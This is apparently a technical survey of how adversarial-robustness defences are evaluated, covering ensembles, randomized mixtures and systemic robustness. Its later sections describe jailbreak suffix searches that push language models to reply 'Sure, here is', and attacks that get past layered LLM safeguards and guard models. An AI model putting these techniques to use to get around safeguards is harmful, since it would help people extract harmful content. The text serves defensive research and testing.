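A weak attack can lower the measured rate of transfer to other models without lowering the success rate on the model it was built to fool. In the digit networks that Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from an image on average, and the second network's was 0.32 farther. For an image at exactly these distances, a change of size 1.7 fools only the first network, while a change of size 2 fools both. Since both changes fool the first network, success on the attacked model does not show that an attack is strong enough to test transfer.

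The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives error rates in per cent for three attacks that used the same surrogate, photographs and budget of 16 brightness levels. GRA is an attack designed to transfer well, and HGD is a defence that removes noise from an image before classifying it.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | HGD | Adversarially trained model |
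|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Nearly three-quarters of the photographs altered with GRA fool HGD, even though GRA does slightly worse than the other two attacks on the surrogate itself. A tester who used only the plain attack would conclude that HGD blocks nearly all transfer. However, recent attacks are not always strong. Wang and colleagues found that some published methods do no better than established baselines under equal conditions.

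The last column overstates the attacks' success because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, including answers that were wrong before the attack. The adversarially trained ImageNet model in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison misclassified 37% of clean photographs. If the benchmark's model is similar, most of the 39.7% under the plain attack consists of ordinary mistakes, and GRA's extra ten points are a much larger proportional increase in errors caused by the attack than the raw figures suggest.

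### Re-testing ensembles

Researchers who re-tested combined defences mostly gave the attacker full knowledge of the combination. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They examined three combinations:

- Feature squeezing compares a model's answer on an image with its answers on simplified versions, such as one with fewer colours and one with the details smoothed out.
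- A set of specialist classifiers concentrates on groups of classes that are easily confused.
- The third combination puts together three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed independently.

For each combined defence tested, an attacker who knew all the components could defeat them with a single small perturbation to the image, even though the components worked in different ways.

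Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 published defences, including ADP and EMPIR. EMPIR is an ensemble whose models differ in the precision at which they store numbers. Developers had already tested most of the 13 defences with adaptive attacks of their own. Later researchers concluded that testing a defence with an attack that broke an earlier one is not enough, and that testers have to fit the attack to the defence.

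The original attack on ADP was weak mostly because it stopped too early, so Yang and colleagues did not have to adapt it much to the defence. At a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, their longer attack reduced ADP's accuracy to 0.4%, from the reported 30.4%.

*MORA* (2022) re-tested ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS and traced their inflated scores to gradient masking and to the diversity itself. A standard attack on an ensemble adds up the models' gradients, which partly cancel if training has made them point in different directions. The attack in *MORA* instead changes how much weight each model gets as the search goes on.

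This attack reduced most of the ensembles to 0% accuracy or close to it, with a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 or 0.01 on CIFAR-100. In the earlier TRS experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 0.02 was 15.1% for TRS and 10.5% for DVERGE. The new attack changed the results much less for DVERGE combined with adversarial training when the ensemble averaged its models' probabilities or scores. Adversarial training had given those models some robustness that did not depend on confusing the attacker.

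Results for ensembles that average their models' probabilities do not carry over directly to separate copies. Suppose there are two classes, and three models assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 to the correct one. The average is 0.38, so the ensemble is wrong, although two of the three models are right. If each model belonged to a different client, only one client would get a wrong answer. Results for ensembles that take a vote are a closer guide to how separate copies would perform.

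Strong single models are much less sensitive to the choice of attack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one attack with a combination of 17 on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, and the measured robustness differed by less than one percentage point. The comparison with diversity-trained ensembles is not entirely fair, because the top-ranked models had already passed tough tests. Still, a one-point error is unlikely to change anyone's choice of defence, whereas ADP lost 30 points with a budget of 0.02.

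### Random mixtures of models

A randomised ensemble draws one of its models at random for each input and returns that model's answer. It resembles a set of separate copies more closely than a voting ensemble does. If an attacker knows every copy but not which one the victim has, the victim's expected accuracy is the same as that of a random mixture:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \,\mathbb{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) = y\}$$

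Here $\alpha_i$ is the probability of drawing model $f_i$, or the share of clients who have it, and the bracketed term is 1 if that model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise.

In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers resists certain attackers better. They built mixtures using boosted adversarial training, in which the first model gets ordinary adversarial training and the second trains on adversarial examples crafted against the first. This is a simple form of differential adversarial training, because the two models learn from different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the mixture seemed up to 15 points more robust than the first model alone.

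The test followed the usual advice to attack a random defence's average behaviour rather than a single random draw. At each step, PGD followed the gradient of the models' average loss, weighted by the probability of drawing each model. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when the models are linear.

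Testing a mixture of classifiers with the attack that maximises average loss can overstate the mixture's accuracy. Suppose a mixture uses each of two linear classifiers half the time. Their weights are perpendicular and have length 1, both have a margin of 0.45 on an image, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5. An attack straight at the first classifier cuts its margin by 0.5 and fools it, which lowers the mixture's accuracy on this image to 50%. An attack midway between the two directions cuts each margin by only 0.35 and fools neither, but it produces a higher average loss, 0.65 compared with 0.61. A test that searches for the highest average loss therefore finds the midway attack and measures an accuracy of 100%.

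The attack in effect targets an average classifier that may not be part of the mixture. The two gradients can cancel completely, and then the search does not move. GAL and TRS train models towards perpendicular gradients, so diversity training can raise a mixture's score under this test by more than it raises the mixture's actual robustness.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a replacement called ARC, which considers the models one at a time and judges a perturbation by how many answers it makes wrong. They proved that when all the models are linear and classify the original image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists within the budget. They then re-tested mixtures made with boosted adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under L∞ attacks, with a budget of 4 brightness levels for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs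 of house numbers.

| Dataset | First model alone | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The apparent gain turns into a loss on every dataset. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested five architectures on CIFAR-10. The mixture scored 9 to 15 points above the first model under the average-loss attack, but 3 to 6 points below it under ARC.

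A short calculation would have shown, without a new attack, that the 61.1% accuracy reported for the CIFAR-10 mixture under attack was impossible. The mixtures used the first model about 90% of the time, and that model's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 45.7%. An attacker who ignored the second model would therefore leave the mixture with at most 0.9 × 45.7 + 0.1 × 100 = 51.1% accuracy, even if the second model classified every image correctly. ARC's figure of 40.7% is close to 0.9 × 45.7 = 41.1%, as we would expect if the second model classified no images correctly under attack.

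Running the flawed attack with ten random restarts did not help, and the measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. The restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss, which can fool fewer models, as in the linear example. A stable result after many restarts is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attack maximizes the wrong quantity.

### The same test on DVERGE models

Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a mixture from three published DVERGE models, each drawn a third of the time. Its transfer matrix looked excellent, with each model correctly classifying about 87% of the images altered to attack one of the others, though none of those altered to attack itself. An attacker who targeted one model would therefore leave the mixture about 58% accurate on average.

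When the attacker knew all three models, the average-loss attack cut accuracy to 43.4%, about the same as for a single adversarially trained network. ARC cut it to 14.9%, which means that each altered image fooled, on average, more than two and a half of the three models.

This result exposes a limit of every transfer matrix. Each cell records only whether the perturbation a tester crafted on one model also fools another, so the matrix can miss other perturbations within the budget that would fool both. The DVERGE models had learned to resist attacks crafted on a single model, but they still shared many weaknesses that an attacker could find by searching all the models together. A client with only one copy cannot run that search directly, but colluding clients could run it on their own copies, and a single client could try it on its own imitations of the other copies.

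The collusion tests by Kim and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues do not establish how well such a search would work, because both relied on averages. An average can hide a weak individual copy, as the linear example shows.

### When a mixture can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two models is more robust than the better of the two. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each model. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but no single perturbation fools both. A mixture helps if and only if

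$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best choice is then to use each model half the time, and the attacker succeeds on average with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P\right)$$

Suppose the attacker can fool the first model on 50% of images and the second on 60%, and $P$ is 30%. Since 30% is more than the 10-point difference between the models, mixing them lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If $P$ were only 5%, the defender should use the first model all the time.

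The condition explains why boosted adversarial training failed. An attacker could fool the second model on practically every image, so $\eta_2$ was 1. For the CIFAR-10 mixture in the table, $\eta_1$ was about 0.543, so the difference between them was about 0.457. $P$ cannot be larger than $\eta_1$, so the two models would have needed separate weaknesses on at least 84% of the images where the first was vulnerable. The theorem also rules out 90% as a uniquely best share for the first model, since only an even split or a single model can be uniquely best. The original search settled on 90% because of errors in the attack.

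An attacker can always target only the most common model, so even ideal diversity across $M$ equally vulnerable models cannot reduce the success rate below $1/M$ of its original value, or half with two models. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that transfer makes a large $P$ very hard to achieve in practice.

BARRE is a training method that adds models to a mixture one at a time. Its developers report that it matches the robustness of adversarial training, and of the ensemble method MRBoost, with less computation. MRBoost is more robust than one adversarially trained network of the same design, but it needs about four times as much computation for each answer. When they allowed a single network the same computation as MRBoost, adversarial training made it just as robust. Comparing an ensemble with a small single model can therefore make a gain from extra computation look like a gain from diversity.

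### A default setting that weakens robust surrogates

A client under differential adversarial training can use its adversarially trained model as a surrogate, so a test needs strong attacks made from such a model. Jiang and Chen found that these attacks are weaker when they randomly shrink the image and pad it back to its original size at every step. Many transfer attacks do this by default because it keeps them from relying on details peculiar to the surrogate, and researchers have generally assumed that it always improves transfer.

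The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, of momentum attacks against undefended networks. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 16 brightness levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and surrogate | Without resizing | Resizing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 83.9 | 84.4 |
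| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 29.1 | 20.7 |

On both datasets, resizing weakens attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate. On CIFAR-10, a tester who used resizing with this surrogate would miss more than a quarter of the successful attacks and overestimate the victim's robustness. Jiang and Chen suggest a possible explanation: resizing distorts the gradient on every surrogate, but it also averages out noise that only an ordinary network's gradient has.

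On CIFAR-100, however, the effect was at most 1.5 points, and resizing did not clearly hurt robust surrogates. The victim models in the table were undefended, whereas the clients' models would be adversarially trained, so the size of the error in a test of ARMOR or pFedDef is unknown. A tester can easily avoid the problem by running each attack with and without resizing and keeping the stronger result.

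The table also shows that the adversarially trained surrogate did far better than the ordinary one on ImageNet but far worse on CIFAR-10. A malicious client on CIFAR-10 might therefore do more damage to undefended victims with an ordinary network it trained itself than with the robust copy it received.

The study also shows that a result can look different depending on which images are counted and which source of variation is measured. Resizing lowered the robust ImageNet surrogate's success rate by 10.3 points across all images, but by 12.1 points across only those the victim had classified correctly. When Jiang and Chen repeated the attack with new random choices, the average success rate varied by only about 0.3 points. This understates the uncertainty, because the loss differed much more between victims. When they accounted for that difference, the 95% interval for the 12.1-point loss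 ran from 7.2 to 16.9 points. In a test of per-client copies, the differences between pairs of clients likewise matter more than the differences between repeated runs.

### Tests that a per-client defence should pass

Each of the following tests would have caught at least one of these errors.

1. Publish the transfer matrix in both directions, keep the diagonal out of the average, and report the worst pair and the most exposed client. A provider with 1,000 clients has 999,000 ordered pairs and can test only a sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs is badly exposed, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs are, but that could still mean thousands.

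2. Strengthen the attack until the results stop getting worse. ADP's scores came from attacks that ended too soon, and HGD looked safe until it faced an attack designed for transfer. The tester should add steps and restarts and also change the method, because more of the same did not repair the average-loss attack.

3. Compare every complicated attack with simple ones. An attack on a whole set of models should do at least as much damage as an attack on its most common member. The mixtures from boosted adversarial training failed this check by ten points on CIFAR-10.

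4. Attack all the copies together, and count how many of them each altered image fools. The DVERGE models did well when the attacker used one of them and badly when the attacker used all three. The result of a joint attack is a cautious estimate of what colluders, or a client with good imitations, might achieve.

5. Craft attacks on the clients' own adversarially trained copies, on the shared model from which the copies came, and on ordinary networks. For each surrogate, the tester should tune settings such as random resizing separately.

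6. State which images count, and give clean accuracy on the same images. Otherwise a model's ordinary mistakes can pass for successful attacks, or an inaccurate model can look robust because the tester has left its mistakes out.

7. Include a control in which every client gets the same adversarially trained model, with as much data and computation as the diverse set used in total. The tester should then let a malicious client attack this shared model with full access. ARMOR's experiments had no such control.

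## Measuring shared vulnerability across a whole set of models

One altered image can fool several models even when attacks rarely transfer between any two of them, as happened with the DVERGE models and the four disjoint models of Abdelnabi and Fritz. When each attack was crafted on all four disjoint models together, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every one, so a single altered image usually fooled the whole set.

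### Systemic adversarial robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many attacks it takes to compromise most of a model pool. An altered input "breaks" a model if the model gives an unacceptable answer to it, such as the wrong class. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of altered versions of an input that together break a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models M:

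$$\mathrm{SAR} = \frac{1}{M}\min\Bigl\{\,|X| : X \subseteq T_x,\ \Bigl|\bigcup_{x'\in X} C(x')\Bigr| \ge \tau \Bigr\}$$

Here $T_x$ is the set of all permitted altered versions of the input $x$, $C(x')$ is the set of models that $x'$ breaks, and τ is the number of models the attacker has to break. The result is averaged over many inputs.

Suppose there are ten models and the attacker wants to break 90% of them. No single altered image breaks nine, but one breaks six and a second breaks three of the other four. Two images are enough, so SAR at 90% coverage is 2/10, or 0.2.

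An average transfer rate such as ARMOR's AATR can't give this number, because the average doesn't show whether different attacks fool the same clients. If two attacks each fool half the clients, together they may fool anywhere from half to all of them.

SAR also depends on the size of the pool. It can't be lower than 1/M, so the four disjoint models' SAR of about 0.25 is close to the minimum. If the provider in the example added an exact duplicate of each model, two images would still break 90% of the pool, but SAR would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. SAR is therefore safest to compare between pools of the same size.

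### The greedy estimate

Finding the smallest set of inputs is a version of the set cover problem, which is impractical to solve exactly for large cases. The attacker also has no list of useful inputs to choose from and has to search for each one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm:

1. Craft an altered input against all the models together.
2. Remove the models that it breaks.
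3. Craft another version of the original input against the remaining models.
4. Repeat until the required share of the pool is broken, then count the inputs.

If a joint attack breaks none of the remaining models, the algorithm falls back on a white-box attack.

The count is an upper bound on the true minimum, because the inputs found do break the required number of models. A smaller set may exist if the attack missed an input that breaks more models, or if the greedy algorithm's rule of always picking the input that breaks the most remaining models led to a larger set than necessary. Suppose there are six models, and one input breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first two inputs are enough to break all six models, but the algorithm starts with the third because it breaks the most, and then needs both of the others to break models 3 and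 6.

A theorem limits how much the greedy choices can add. If $k^*$ is the true minimum and $\hat k$ the greedy count, then

$$k^* \le \hat k \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*$$

where α measures the quality of the attack. With α = 0.5, each attack breaks at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would. In the example with ten models, τ is 9 and $k^*$ is 2. A perfect attack (α = 1) would need at most six inputs. With α = 0.5, the formula allows ten, which is no help, since nine inputs would be enough even if each broke only one model.

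Nobody can observe α in practice. No efficient attack is likely to guarantee any α above zero either, because such a guarantee would solve the NP-hard problem of verifying neural networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a guide to when the algorithm works well, not a certificate.

A low estimate is good evidence that models share weaknesses, but a high one may only mean that the attack was weak. For images, the joint attack runs PGD on the average loss of the remaining models. Dbouk and Shanbhag found this kind of search unreliable when models' gradients differ, so the estimate may be inflated more for diverse pools than for uniform ones.

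### Pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers:

- In the low-diversity pool, all models had the same small, fully connected design and trained on the same data in the same order. Only their random starting points differed.
- In the medium-diversity pool, the models also trained on different samples of the data, with random distortions of the images and a penalty on large parameters.
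- The high-diversity pool added differences in architecture, with 16 convolutional networks and four fully connected ones.

The attack took 40 PGD steps from each of three random starts. Pools could have very different SAR even when their models were about equally robust individually, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference. Clients in federated averaging share an architecture, so they are more like the first two pools than the third.

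A second experiment used distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When 20 students learned from the same teacher, the pool as a whole became easier to compromise, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that the same altered images fooled more of the students. ARMOR does roughly the reverse by training each copy towards a different reference.

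### Language models that learn from the same teacher

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed language models may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways. Distillation could add to this, since many developers train their models on the outputs of a few leading ones.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured SAR before and after such training. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. In the main experiments, each attack added a short suffix to the request. A generator trained on earlier jailbreaks proposed the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and a search added ten more. The search kept the suffixes most likely to make all the remaining models begin their replies with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A separate classifier judged whether the replies were harmful.

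The medium pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large pool had eight models from five developers. The models in both pools were trained first on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and then on traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows averages over 100 harmful requests.

| Pool | Training | Suffixes needed to break all models | SAR, all models | SAR, half the models |
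|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (6) | Original | 3.26 | 0.543 | 0.203 |
| Medium (6) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 | 0.512 | 0.202 |
| Medium (6) | DeepSeek-R1, then Opus 4.6 | 1.73 | 0.288 | 0.168 |
| Large (8) | Original | 5.41 | 0.676 | 0.255 |
| Large (8) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.07 | 0.509 | 0.186 |
| Large (8) | DeepSeek-R1, then Opus 4.6 | 3.82 | 0.478 | 0.175 |

For attacks that have to break every model, training on DeepSeek-R1 traces lowered SAR by 6% in the medium pool and 25% in the large one. Training on Opus traces then lowered it by a further 44% in the medium pool and 6% in the large one. Neither teacher was consistently more harmful. Because the Opus training always came second, the results don't show its effect alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trends with other attacks.

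The results in the table and abstract use traces from Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's appendix compares eight other models with versions trained on traces attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weaker because it uses 25 requests for the original models and 22 for the trained ones, with each set selected separately.

A third pool had ten small models, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, the pool's SAR at 85% coverage had fallen by 15.0%, but the models' average individual robustness had fallen by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training.

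This difference could arise without the models becoming more alike. If each suffix has an independent 30% chance of breaking each model, it takes about 6.5 suffixes to break 90% of a large pool. If the chance rises to 35%, it takes about 5.3. A 7% drop in each model's chance of resisting a given suffix, from 70% to 65%, therefore cuts the number of suffixes needed by 17%, even though the models' failures remain independent. The digit experiment is better evidence of growing overlap, because individual attack success there hardly changed.

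The scoring can also make one model's weakness look like a weakness of the whole pool. If the search never breaks the required number of models, SAR is set to 1. Suppose two suffixes break seven of eight models and no suffix breaks the last, so SAR for all eight is 1. If training weakens only that last model and a third suffix breaks it, SAR falls to 0.375, although the other seven have not changed. This effect can't fully explain the results in the large pool, where SAR also fell by 27% after DeepSeek-R1 training when the attacker had to break only half the models.

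Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no control in which each model learned from a different teacher, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from sharing a teacher and how much from further training of any kind, which can weaken a model's safeguards. The original models in the medium pool also appear to be base models without safety training. Such a model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it doesn't follow the request, and training on another model's answers could change that.

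*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) separates these effects better. In each of three pairs of models, a student trained on a teacher's answers to harmless requests and, to preserve its safeguards, on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests. After training, jailbreaks crafted on the student worked better against the teacher in all three pairs. The teacher had not changed, so it can't have become easier to attack. In one pair, a measure of how similarly the two models represent text rose from 0.28 to 0.42. However, the experiment measured transfer from student to teacher, not between two students of the same teacher.

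Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how much diversity existing models had and how much remained after the models learned from a shared teacher. They discuss ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS as related work, but did not measure SAR for models trained with these methods or any other kind of differential training.

### Failures that come from the data

Models can also fail together when nobody attacks them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the probability that every model in a set misclassifies the same ordinary input, as when every bank wrongly rejects the same loan applicant. If three models train on independent data and each has a 20% chance of error on an input, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if the models are identical.

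When all the models train on one dataset, retraining them with new random choices helps only with errors that depend on those choices. It may not help if the data lack relevant examples. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. A provider who trains many copies on one dataset probably faces a similar limit, because making the copies differ can't add information the dataset lacks.

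### Layered safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (first posted in August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards for a language model fail on different jailbreaks. They placed seven existing safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model, and did not train any safeguard to fail differently from the others.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search to write prompts meant to get past each safeguard, one for each of 100 harmful requests. They did the same for the model without protection, which gave 800 prompts, and then tested all 800 against each safeguard. In the table, the breach rate is the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

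| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Model's own response returned | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 800 | 0.735 |
| Probe of an early layer | 0 | 800 | 0.735 |
| Detector of unusual tokens | 7 | 793 | 0.728 |
| Probe of a middle layer | 30 | 770 | 0.711 |
| Added instruction to refuse harmful requests | 0 | 3 | 0.713 |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.570 |
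| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 786 | 14 | 0.014 |
| None | – | 800 | 0.735 |

With the guard model excluded, prompts breached the safeguard they were written for at an average rate of 0.717 and the other safeguards at 0.695. Alotaibi and Ahmed reject the usual reading of such similar rates in a transfer matrix, that attacks transfer almost perfectly, because four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own response to nearly every prompt. A search against one of these four was in effect a search against the unprotected model, so it had no particular safeguard to adapt to.

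The full matrix shows that both averages count the unprotected model as if it were another safeguard. Without that model, the averages are about 0.71 and 0.69, and the gap between them is the same. Each search was run only once, so there is no estimate of how much this small gap would vary by chance. Prompts written against the added instruction were somewhat specialised, breaching that instruction at a rate 0.09 higher than prompts from the other searches.

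Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked each safeguard separately, this time with three replicates, and compared which of the 100 requests led to a breach. They used a correlation that is 1 when two safeguards fail on exactly the same requests and 0 when their failures are unrelated. Without the guard model, the average over pairs was 0.585. Much of this correlation reflects that some requests are easier for an attacker than others, rather than weaknesses the safeguards share. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that. Accounting for the difficulty of the requests lowered the average correlation between safeguards to 0.171.

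*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect in a study of 150 models. Vulnerability to individual prompts had a correlation of 0.811 between models trained on the same mix of data. After removing the effects of the jailbreak's template and the harmful behaviour requested, the average correlation was 0.421, only slightly above the 0.365 for models trained on different mixes. A test of per-client copies needs a similar adjustment, since two copies can fail on the same images because those images are easy to attack.

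Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often they would fail together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the six safeguards other than the guard model, they expected a breach rate of 0.473, based on the requests for which every safeguard had failed separately. An attack on the combination succeeded at a rate of 0.573.

The guard model's apparent strength depended on the attack. The original search got past it in only 3% of attempts. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time while trying about a thirtieth as many prompts.
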